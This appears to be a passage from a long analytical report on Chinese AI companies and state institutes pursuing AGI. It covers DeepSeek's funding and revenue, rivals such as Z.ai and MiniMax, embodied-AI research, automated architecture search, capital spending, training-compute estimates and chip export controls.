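Sales have still grown quickly. The Information reported revenue of about 475 million yuan ($71 million) for the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025, along with a net loss. By September, Liang was telling investors that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, according to *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. That would be about $83 million a month, up from an average of $10 million from January to July.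 Sales may have jumped over the summer, or the $1 billion figure may be extrapolated from a few unusually good weeks.

DeepSeek has also started investing in robotics, which is supposed to be the last step in Liang's plan. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* reports that the company owns 2% of the robot maker Unitree and has agreed to lead a funding round worth tens of millions of dollars for the robotics start-up Winverse AI. This hardly contradicts the plan, because the sums are tiny next to the roughly 156 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in 2026.

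How DeepSeek expands will be a better guide to its priorities. Semafor reports that the company wants every department to grow to at least twice its current size, so that it can be a "driving force" in AGI development. If the research teams grow fastest, DeepSeek is doing what Liang told investors it would, but if the sales and product teams do, it will become more like its rivals.

### Other companies with the same ambition

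Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University, where its co-founder Tang Jie is a professor. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, says in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that AGI has been the company's goal since its founding. He thinks AGI can probably be achieved "as long as we define the goal properly", and mentions the view that AI would count as AGI if it reached the average human level across various capabilities. Z.ai has its own definition, so it can decide when it has succeeded, which makes the goal less demanding than it sounds.

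Zhang's approach to AGI is to start with human abilities, identify those that models still lack, and keep improving a single general-purpose model. He sees little point in separate models for medicine or finance, because developers can add specialist data to the general model's training. Semafor reports that Z.ai plans to spend the proceeds of a domestic share listing on AGI, which would be a costly commitment if it follows through. Zhang does not expect one company to take the whole market while the technology is still changing quickly, so he has less reason to care about reaching AGI first than someone who believes in the dominance doctrine.

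Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in 2023, also with the stated aim of building AGI. He first focused on long context, which lets a model take in very long documents, and then moved towards agents. In 2025 Moonshot cut back its advertising for the Kimi chatbot and released the weights of a very large model, Kimi K2. DeepSeek's sudden popularity had already made it much harder to win users by advertising, so this shift may not have been purely a choice of research over market share. Investors are still interested, and Jiang put Moonshot's valuation at $30 billion in June 2026.

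Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has stated the most ambitious aim. In a speech in September 2025, he said AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence was the final goal. In his account, AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. Alibaba has backed this aim with heavy spending on data centres, and NDTV reports that it recruited Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind to work on its Qwen models. However, Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, so saying that superintelligence will need enormous amounts of computing helps promote its services. That business could justify the data centres even if Wu were wrong about superintelligence.

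Tencent's AGI ambition may belong more to one scientist than to the company. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said his "personal goal" was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. According to NDTV, he called for basic research and frontier exploration alongside product development, but suggested that China's advantage may lie in smaller, cheaper models that handle everyday tasks reliably. Tencent has also invested about 20 billion yuan over the two rounds in DeepSeek, which wants to build AGI. However, Tencent has no vote on how DeepSeek spends the money, and the investment may also be a hedge in case Tencent's own laboratory falls behind.

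ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, researches AI models in a division called Seed. In early 2025 it hired Wu Yonghui, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, to lead research there, and set up a programme called Seed Edge for longer-term work on AGI. Both steps suggest that ByteDance takes research seriously, since it needed neither merely to improve its popular Doubao chatbot. But Seed also builds the models behind ByteDance's products, and the company is rich enough to pay for AGI research without making it a priority.

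MiniMax also talks about AGI but has taken an approach that Liang rejects. It develops models for text, speech and video together, and has built consumer products on them, including a companion app called Talkie. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires several senses could defend this as AGI research, but a company that mainly wanted to sell entertainment would do the same.

### Claims about automating AI research

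Several of these companies say they want AI to help build better AI. Liang hopes DeepSeek's next model will help with the company's own development, and calls this the fastest way to AGI, but he expects full self-improvement only after a breakthrough in continual learning that nobody has made. Z.ai also aims to build models that train themselves. MiniMax says its models already write 80% of the company's new code.

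All of this is self-reported, and MiniMax's figure doesn't show whether its research has sped up much. Besides writing code, people have to decide which experiments are worth running, find the computing power for them and work out what the results mean. A company could get 80% of its code from a model and still develop new models at nearly the same pace if its researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips or checking the model's work. The percentage also depends on what the company counts, since routine tests and configuration files can take up many lines.

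A better test would compare how long the same research project takes with and without the model, and would preferably be run by someone outside the company. Qian's point about coding tools implies that a high share of AI-written code is also little evidence of whether a company is aiming at AGI. Liang's remarks are better evidence on that question, because he ranks usefulness to DeepSeek's own developers above usefulness to customers.

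### Those who disagree or dropped out

Some of China's most prominent technology executives do not share the ambition to build AGI. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, and he has long urged developers to build applications instead of more foundation models. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has contrasted American interest in AGI and superintelligence with China's interest in using AI to solve practical problems in industry.

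Li and Ren have commercial interests too. Baidu fell behind newer rivals in language models, which gives Li a reason to play down the importance of having the best one, and Huawei sells equipment to the factories and mines that Ren wants to improve. Li's forecast also predates the reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026. Still, if Chinese technology companies had to talk about AGI to please investors or officials, Li and Ren would have done so as well.

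Other companies gave up on the most expensive work. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training very large models and began building business products on other companies' models. Baichuan, once another leading start-up, narrowed its focus to medicine. Both had raised large sums during the excitement after ChatGPT's release, but changed course when it became clear how much money they would need to keep up. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, could hold out longer because he had a hedge fund. This suggests that many Chinese companies with AGI ambitions will pursue them only while they have funding.

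### Is the talk of AGI marketing?

A sceptic could explain most of these statements as marketing. The promise of AGI makes today's losses look like an investment in something enormous. It also appeals to officials, some of whom attended the event where Yao described his goal, and helps to attract and keep talented researchers, who can choose where to work. Liang seems especially concerned about keeping them. In 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek梁文鋒：將長期投入AGI，商業收益最大化非現時目標* (2026), he calls a stable team the one interest he cannot compromise on, and says the funding round reduced the risk of losing people because employees received share options.

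DeepSeek's funding terms are the best evidence against the view that companies talk about AGI only to attract investors. Liang put in 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of his own money, and Bloomberg had estimated his entire fortune at $16.7 billion before the round. A founder who was only using AGI to raise money from others would hardly need to invest so much himself. Liang also told potential investors that he would not maximise profit, and asked them to give up their votes and lock up their money for five years. He was already talking about AGI in 2023, three years before he had shares to sell.

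The terms show that Liang was willing to give up a great deal to keep control of DeepSeek's research. They are not conclusive evidence that he is sincere about AGI, because investors were so eager to get in that he could demand almost anything. The round also more than doubled his fortune on paper, and control of the company would be just as useful to him if he changed his mind about AGI. But together with his consistency since 2023 and the products he has refused to build, the terms make it very likely that he means what he says, though they are no evidence about anyone else's sincerity.

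The best evidence for doubting these companies' talk of AGI is their rush to the stock market. Z.ai and MiniMax are already listed in Hong Kong, and in June 2026 investors valued Z.ai at $95 billion, well above DeepSeek's valuation at the time. A company valued that highly has a strong incentive to keep its shareholders excited about AGI. Even DeepSeek has moved away from what the article translated by Sinocism describes as Liang's old principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". It hired a chief financial officer in September, and 刘 cites market reports that it plans to file for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027.

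A listing is also an ordinary way to pay for expensive research, so a company that sincerely wanted to build AGI might do the same. How it spends the money is a better test of its sincerity. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and DeepSeek's would give outsiders the first reliable figures on how much it spends on research compared with sales. Public shareholders may also be less patient than Tencent and CATL if continual learning takes ten years.

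## State-backed institutes and routes beyond language models

Several publicly funded institutes in China name general intelligence as their aim, so they are the most direct evidence on whether the state supports AGI research. They need to impress officials rather than investors. Some use methods that most companies are putting off, such as developing a simulated child or teaching robots by trial and error.

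### BIGAI and its digital child

Zhu Songchun ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years before he founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020. The World Robot Conference's exhibitor profile of BIGAI lists the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology as the institute's supporters. According to CSET, the institute recruited about 30 top scientists from leading American and British universities.

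Zhu told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. In October 2022 BIGAI began hosting China's only National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence. This is real recognition, but China has hundreds of national key laboratories.

BIGAI has chosen not to build very large language models. Its slogan is "small data, big task", meaning that an agent should learn from a few examples and then handle many kinds of problem, as a child does. Its best-known product is Tong Tong, a digital girl in a simulated world. Zhu says in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that this world began as a small room with toys on a desk, where Tong Tong learned to pick up objects and pile them into shapes. His team then added a room to walk around in, an apartment with parents and a younger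 brother, a kindergarten, and a town where she must deal with many different people to solve a problem. In 2024 the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, named Tong Tong one of its ten most significant achievements, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024).

This is a reasonable way to train an agent, but Zhu's team designs the world, so making it bigger does not prove that the agent has become more general. The evidence would be stronger if Tong Tong could cope in a world that someone else had built.

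Zhu says that most people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise funds. His own institute depends on the same term for its public money, but he has built it around an unfashionable method, which suggests he isn't just following the excitement.

### Other institutes in Beijing and Shanghai

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a separate institute despite the similar name, takes a broader view of how to reach AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that BAAI's founder, Huang Tiejun, sees three paths: models that learn from huge amounts of data, embodied models, and emulation of the brain. BAAI also predicted that world models would emerge as the main path in 2026. "Toward Embodied AGI", a review co-written by BAAI researcher Wang Yequan, describes embodiment as either an essential route to AGI or part of its definition.

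Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants to combine general models with specialist ones, and puts learning through a body at the final stage. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) describes a conference session on AGI and science where he discussed AI with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Such statements are good evidence of what both institutes' leaders find promising, but they do not show how much of the budget goes to it.

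### Wuhan

The Wuhan programme is larger and harder to interpret. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In the first, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" in 2021. The Institute of Automation also leads a Wuhan research institute with a planned staff of 200. The two institutes and Huawei built Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data, whose third version has a claimed 100 billion parameters.

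The model runs at a computing centre that also reportedly serves 300 companies. The centre reached 400 petaflops (4 × 10^17 operations a second) in September 2024, about as much as one of the 1,024-chip centres in the industry ministry's "AGI" funding round. Officials expected all the computing centres in Wuhan to reach a combined 75 times that capacity in 2025, but they also handle other work, such as genome sequencing and defence research.

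The second project belongs to an institute that Peking University set up in Wuhan in 2022, with Zhu as its chief scientist. Its main output is a "large-scale social simulator", which had reached version 1.0 by October 2024. A BIGAI researcher says it models a virtual society of millions of people so that officials can try out decisions before making them. Zhu also mentions early warning and monitoring people's movements.

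Hannas and colleagues think the simulator is meant to lead to AGI as well as help officials. In their account, AI will learn from the life of the city, use what it learns to govern the city better, and develop into AGI by repeating this cycle. Wu Zhiqiang, who runs the institute with Zhu, describes the simulator as a form of AGI. However, most of the uses he and Zhu list are ordinary aims of urban surveillance and planning, which a simulator could serve without becoming generally intelligent.

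There is also little evidence of national backing. The Wuhan report quotes a passage on simulated environments from what it calls the National Natural Science Foundation's guide for AGI research, but the passage does not mention Wuhan. Hannas and Chang's later report on embodied AI translates the same guide's title as "Explainable, Generalizable Next-Generation AI".

### Learning through a body

Qian finds that other Chinese founders, professors and directors of state institutes have plans for a self-improving machine similar to those behind Tong Tong and the simulator. A robot that has to carry a full cup of water across a room can illustrate how such a plan works.

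1. The robot perceives the scene through several senses. Cameras show it the cup and the furniture, touch sensors measure its grip, and a language model interprets the instruction.
2. A world model predicts what each possible movement would do. Reasoning models search through steps written in language, whereas a world model works with states of the world, such as the water tilting towards the rim if the arm speeds up.
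3. The robot carries out the movement with the best predicted result.
4. It compares the result with the prediction and the goal. If the water spills, that error becomes a training signal, and the robot updates its model before the next attempt.

Supporters think this loop could take AI past the limits of human writing. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that a fixed dataset, however large, contains only what people have already expressed, while each action in the physical world produces new data.

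Leading American laboratories put more hope in recursive self-improvement through coding, where a model writes and tests the software for its successor. Most of this process runs on computers, so its speed depends heavily on chips. A robot learning from its actions has to wait for physical results, such as water spilling. Developers can speed this up by using many robots at once or training in simulation, but a simulation helps only as far as it resembles the real world. Qian therefore expects self-improvement through embodied AI to take far longer.

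Nobody has closed it yet, though several companies and local governments are building parts of it. Alibaba and Ant Group have released models that serve as robot "brains", and some cities pay for training camps where hundreds of robots practise tasks, partly under human remote control. The robots' models are still fragile. LIBERO-Plus, published in November 2025 by a team at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, tests whether models that do well on standard robot benchmarks can cope with a slightly different camera angle or starting position. The team presented the test as exposing the models' weakness.

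Chinese researchers also disagree about the role of embodiment, or giving AI a physical body. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to interact first with people through language, then with virtual worlds, and only then with the physical world. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also puts robots last, but Zhang, unlike Liang, thinks AI needs the physical world to become generally intelligent. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks large models will remain the core of future AI. Many of these researchers see embodiment as an addition to language models rather than a replacement.

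### A hundred architectures in two days

Some state-backed research in China is much closer to the American loop. The Shanghai Innovation Institute opened in September 2024 to train doctoral students, and had partnerships with 31 universities a year later. At its first anniversary event, it announced that an AI system had discovered over 100 new network architectures in two days, and that a human expert needs an average of 2,000 hours to find one. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Innovation Institute marks first anniversary with AI innovations* (2025) repeats both figures.

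The technical paper behind the claim, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is more modest. It describes a search for better forms of linear attention. In a standard language model, attention compares every word with every other, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a compressed memory instead, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length.

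One part of their system proposed a design and wrote the code, another trained and tested a small model, and a third analysed the results to guide the next attempt. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The team retested about 150 of the designs at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the existing designs it used for comparison. It then trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters.

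The best of the five averaged 52.01 across 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet, the human design the system started from. The weakest beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. Gains of less than a point may be partly noise, because Gated DeltaNet, a later human design that the team rated above DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same comparison. The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed more memory.

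The comparison with human experts is also misleading. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU hours, which would fit into two days only if more than 400 chips ran without a break. The "two days" figure therefore depends largely on how many chips ran in parallel, while 2,000 hours is about one person's working year.

The work is still real automated research, but it falls short of recursive self-improvement because the small models it produced could not replace OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which designed them and did most of the reasoning in the main search. About half of the system's ideas came from a library of human research, and only a tenth were its own. The dependence on American models may not last, since Xu and colleagues later ran shorter searches with a DeepSeek model.

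Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) later applied a similar method to selecting training data and designing learning algorithms in *ASI-Evolve*. They report an average gain of almost 4 points from better data, and gains of up to 12.5 points on a mathematics test from new algorithms. In February 2026 a company that the Shanghai Innovation Institute had incubated announced that its automated system had written 100 research papers in ten days, though this number doesn't measure the papers' quality.

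The researchers are open about their ambition to build self-improving AI, although Qian cites the architecture search as self-improvement research under another name. She is right that the institute's publicity avoids the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. But Yi (2025), a Shanghai newspaper report on the anniversary event, already used the word "superintelligence" (超智能) for the system, and *ASI-Evolve* describes its method as a "closed loop for AI self-improvement".

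### What CSET found in the papers

In 2023 CSET published a study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 to check whether scientists who said they were working towards AGI were doing related research. Hannas, Chang and their colleagues began with a dozen areas where they thought AI needed to improve, including memory, perception, reasoning, embodiment and brain-like hardware. They searched for these in Chinese and English and found about 500 papers.

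They then removed papers on pure neuroscience and ranked the rest. An expert's approval earned a paper two points, while a good journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads earned one each. They used papers with at least three points to find other work by the same authors. After further searches and several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers they judged to be about precursors to AGI. They excluded thousands of others on subjects such as self-driving cars and facial recognition.

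CSET concluded that China was actively researching general AI, with many scientists involved, the work concentrated in Beijing, and foreign partners helping but not driving it. It found papers from 17 of the 20 organisations it had earlier identified as focused on AGI. These 17 averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions in the collection. This supports the idea that the organisations do relevant research, though many are large and publish a lot on many subjects.

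A paper on a precursor is weak evidence of a programme to build AGI because nearly every precursor has other uses. Better robot navigation is useful in a warehouse, and a brain-like chip may use less power. Only 61 of the papers discussed AGI without tackling a more specific problem, and BIGAI accounted for 39. CSET chose the papers for their relevance and made no comparison with another country, so the collection cannot show whether China does more of this research than the United States, where the same search would almost certainly find hundreds of papers.

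CSET acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce its experts' choices and that modelling human thought may not be the quickest route to AGI. The study paid little attention to large language models, which the most prominent Chinese companies now treat as central to AGI. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that human-equivalent AI will eventually have to be embodied, and that China "gets this."

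Official support for embodied AI has grown a great deal since the study. The term entered the premier's annual work report in March 2025, and the Party's Central Committee named it as a priority that October. A 2024 grading guide from the National Library of Standards makes AGI the fifth and final stage of embodied intelligence. But the Beijing city government's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan, and the city could meet both targets without getting any closer to AGI. Hannas and colleagues now warn that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and that the research may only produce better robots.

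### Why China favours the embodied route

Some of the scientists clearly believe in routes beyond language models, and a shortage of chips cannot explain their ideas, because the ideas came first. Zhang Bo pioneered research on embodied AI in China in the 1980s, and Zhu founded BIGAI two years before the United States imposed its broad controls on AI chips in October 2022.

Limited computing power may explain why these ideas became popular. Qian argues that it gives researchers good reason to favour a theory of AGI in which robots and factories matter more. ChinaTalk also describes China's manufacturing strength as an advantage in this field. But Google DeepMind and the American start-up World Labs are building world models too, so the approach also appeals to laboratories with plenty of chips. Training the model that controls a robot also takes chips, and a laboratory short of them could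 instead build language models that need less computing power, as many Chinese companies have.

Official priorities probably explain most of the funding. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a report for the German research institute MERICS, links the policy to labour shortages, rising wages and the wish to keep whole industries in China, and lists AGI only as a possible benefit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) emphasises the slow economy and the ageing population, and says that leadership in embodied AI could "in theory" put China ahead in a race to AGI. As Qian noted, scientists interested in AGI tie their work to such goals. Zhu's social simulator, for example, offers officials a tool for governing cities and gives his agents a larger world to learn in.

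The three explanations apply to different groups. Conviction best explains why Zhang and Zhu started, the chip shortage helps explain why others joined them, and official priorities explain why cities pay for robot training camps. The state funds research aimed at AGI, most clearly at BIGAI, but most of its spending on embodied AI would make sense even if AGI were not a goal.

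## Money, chips and training compute

The leading American laboratories have pursued AGI mainly by training larger models on more chips. A Chinese company doing the same would need a lot of money and a supply of good chips. Chinese technology companies now spend heavily on AI, though far less than American ones, and most of this spending would make sense even if they only wanted to sell cloud services.

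### What the large companies spend

Tencent's capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. A year earlier, quarterly spending was about $1.8 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. Tencent paid for some computing power in advance, which may explain part of the increase.

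Alibaba's spending also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was 67.7 billion yuan in April to June, according to Associated Press' *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (2026), and 50.5 billion in July to September. The two quarters average nearly twice the pace needed to meet Alibaba's plan of spending 380 billion yuan over three years. The Business Times' *Alibaba’s revenue climbs 9% in testament to China’s AI boom* reports that Eddie Wu will go well over that budget.

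ByteDance is a private company and publishes no comparable accounts, so outsiders rely on estimates that group it with other companies. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance will together spend about $102 billion in 2026, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will spend $764 billion, or 7.5 times as much. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing this year, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI.

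The gap looks smaller when spending is measured as a share of revenue. Tencent spent 39% of its quarterly revenue on capital expenditure, about the same share as Google. Alibaba's share was only 19%, but it spent more cash than it brought in that quarter, and in August it launched a $10 billion share sale to pay for computing, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

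However, capital expenditure is a poor measure of how much a company spends on frontier models. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other uses. Alibaba earned 61 billion yuan from AI cloud and computing services in the September quarter, more than its capital expenditure. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* mentions customers in the car, finance and biotechnology industries. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent publishes the share of its computing power that goes to training its own models. OpenAI, which has no comparable cloud business, used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. The share at Alibaba and Tencent is almost certainly well below that.

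### State money

The Bank of China's AI programme has the most impressive headline figure, 1 trillion yuan over five years. That averages 200 billion yuan a year, which Tencent would spend in less than eight months at its latest rate. According to ChinaTalk, the programme consists partly of loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. Borrowers have to repay loans, so such finance suits a data centre with paying tenants better than a laboratory that is far from having a product. The money is for the whole AI industry, including robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. But the bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority, and frontier laboratories could rent space in them like any other customer.

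RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, apparently the same national fund that bought a small stake in DeepSeek. That stake used less than 2% of the fund's money. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund is nearly six times as large, at $47 billion. More Chinese chips would eventually help frontier laboratories, but the government would want its own chip industry even if AGI were not a consideration.

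Subsidised computing is harder to quantify. Local governments offer companies vouchers towards renting chips, and the central government is building a national network to pool capacity from public and private data centres. RAND thinks this support helps the industry but finds that the state allocates chips inefficiently.

None of these programmes has a published figure for spending on frontier models. The clearest figure is the roughly 28 billion yuan (about $4 billion) that state-linked investors put into DeepSeek's second funding round. That is less than a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026 alone.

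### What two prospectuses show

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses show what model development costs in China more clearly than the accounts of Alibaba and Tencent, which also cover shopping and games businesses.

Z.ai spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024 and another 1.595 billion in the first half of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. The half-year figure was about eight times its revenue of 191 million yuan, an enormous risk for a company of its size. Computing made up 1.145 billion yuan, or 72%, of that half-year spending, an annual rate of about $320 million. Epoch's figures imply that OpenAI spent around $17 billion on computing in 2025. Roughly half of that went to research and training, which is about 25 times Z.ai's annual rate.

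MiniMax spent $189 million on research and development in 2024, six times its revenue, according to a summary of its filing by saranormous. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* points out that the company has no training clusters of its own, which its prospectus calls a "light-asset" strategy. It rents computing power instead. iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* reports that MiniMax bought $58.4 million of cloud services from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025, and that the two companies capped these purchases at $115 million for 2026 and $135 million for 2028. A 17% increase in the cap over two years would be very modest for a company planning to scale up training quickly, though MiniMax can also rent from other suppliers.

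Before listing, Z.ai said it would spend 70% of the proceeds on research and development, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By June 2026 MiniMax was preparing a second listing, in Shanghai, which Caixin Global (2026) linked to the soaring cost of computing. Its Hong Kong shares had by then risen more than 400% since January. By November, shares in both companies had fallen to about a tenth of their highs, so each would now have to sell a much larger stake to raise the same amount.

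### The computing behind one model

DeepSeek publishes enough about its models for anyone to estimate their training compute. The usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. DeepSeek uses a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through a small part of the model. The largest version of DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion of them are active for any one token, and only the active ones count towards the computation. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the error.

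The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 150 times as much.

The table repeats the calculation for three newer models, with figures from DeepSeek's technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

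| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1/150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1/200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1/50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1/115 |

DeepSeek's largest model in 2026 therefore took about three times as much computing to train as its largest in 2024. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, so DeepSeek has been scaling up more slowly than the frontier. The gap in compute is probably also larger than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests, because Grok 4 came out in 2025 and newer American models may well have used more.

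DeepSeek isn't China's largest user of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's Doubao-pro took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 1/20 of the figure for Grok 4. Both that estimate and Luong's for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max exceed the total for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

These ratios are rough. The estimates for Grok 4 rely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI calls vague. Measured in chip-hours, the ratio is only 88, with 246 million for Grok 4 and 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3. Both comparisons can be right only if xAI got considerably more work out of each chip-hour than DeepSeek did. The formula also leaves out all training after the main stage, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. This later training took 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, but it has become much more important since.

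The ratios also don't translate directly into ability. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matched the base version of V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the training compute. That was the company's own test, but efficiency gains like this are one reason a laboratory with few chips can keep competing.

### What the final run leaves out

After DeepSeek released V3, many people repeated that it had cost less than $6 million. The figure comes from multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek cautions in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component to see how much it matters. It also excludes salaries.

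Before the final run, a company has to try out designs at several sizes, and many of the attempts fail. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* concludes that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Chips used for research also spend more time idle than chips used for final runs, while researchers find bugs or wait for the next experiment. Z.ai is not a rich company, but its computing bill for half of 2025 was nearly 30 times the widely quoted cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run.

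The final run can also go wrong. While DeepSeek was training V4, the model's error rate sometimes shot up. Engineers could restart from an earlier saved version, but the problem kept coming back until they changed how the model was trained. The formula counts the 33 trillion tokens in the finished run but not the computing lost to these failures.

A company with a small final training run may therefore still have a large research effort. But this is true of American companies too, so it can't explain the gap between V4-Pro and Grok 4.

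### How many chips China can get

Nvidia responded to the American export controls of October 2022 by making weaker chips for the Chinese market. Official exports stopped for a time after Washington tightened the rules on one of these chips, the H20. Washington later allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Beijing then limited H200 imports to protect China's own chip industry, according to Brookings.

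Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speeds, which Epoch AI warns may differ from their real performance. Developers have been slowest to switch to Huawei chips for training. RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware by mid-2025. DeepSeek tested a key part of V4's software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and reported large speed gains on both, but for running models rather than training them from scratch.

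Many of the best chips in China arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That is the central estimate in a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is very uncertain too. On the central estimate, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in all, compared with about 1.7 million in use by OpenAI alone.

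Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. It also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. DePue based the claim on his own research, and it needs independent confirmation.

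A new American rule narrowed the overseas route in November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a data centre at the limit would need about a year to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though a company could still use it for smaller experiments.

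Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025). Reuters reported that in the leaked investor meeting of 2026 he again called computing power the biggest constraint and said China lacked resources more than know-how. RAND notes similar complaints from ByteDance and Baidu. The smuggling and overseas rentals suggest that the shortage is real, even though founders have a motive to blame a foreign government for their companies' limits.

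### Weak belief or a shortage?

The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate thought the small scale of Chinese training showed a lack of belief in AGI. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were spread across many smaller, often underused clusters. The Skeptic argued that someone who expected AGI soon would have put the chips together. The Believer replied that Chinese companies would build large clusters if they could get the chips.

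ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that only 10% to 30% of the country's installed AI chips are working at any given moment, a figure it calls contested. However, DeepSeek could not simply use a million chips spread over many owners as a reserve. The chips differ in make and quality, which makes it hard to train one model on all of them, and most companies cannot order a rival or a local government to hand over its data centre.

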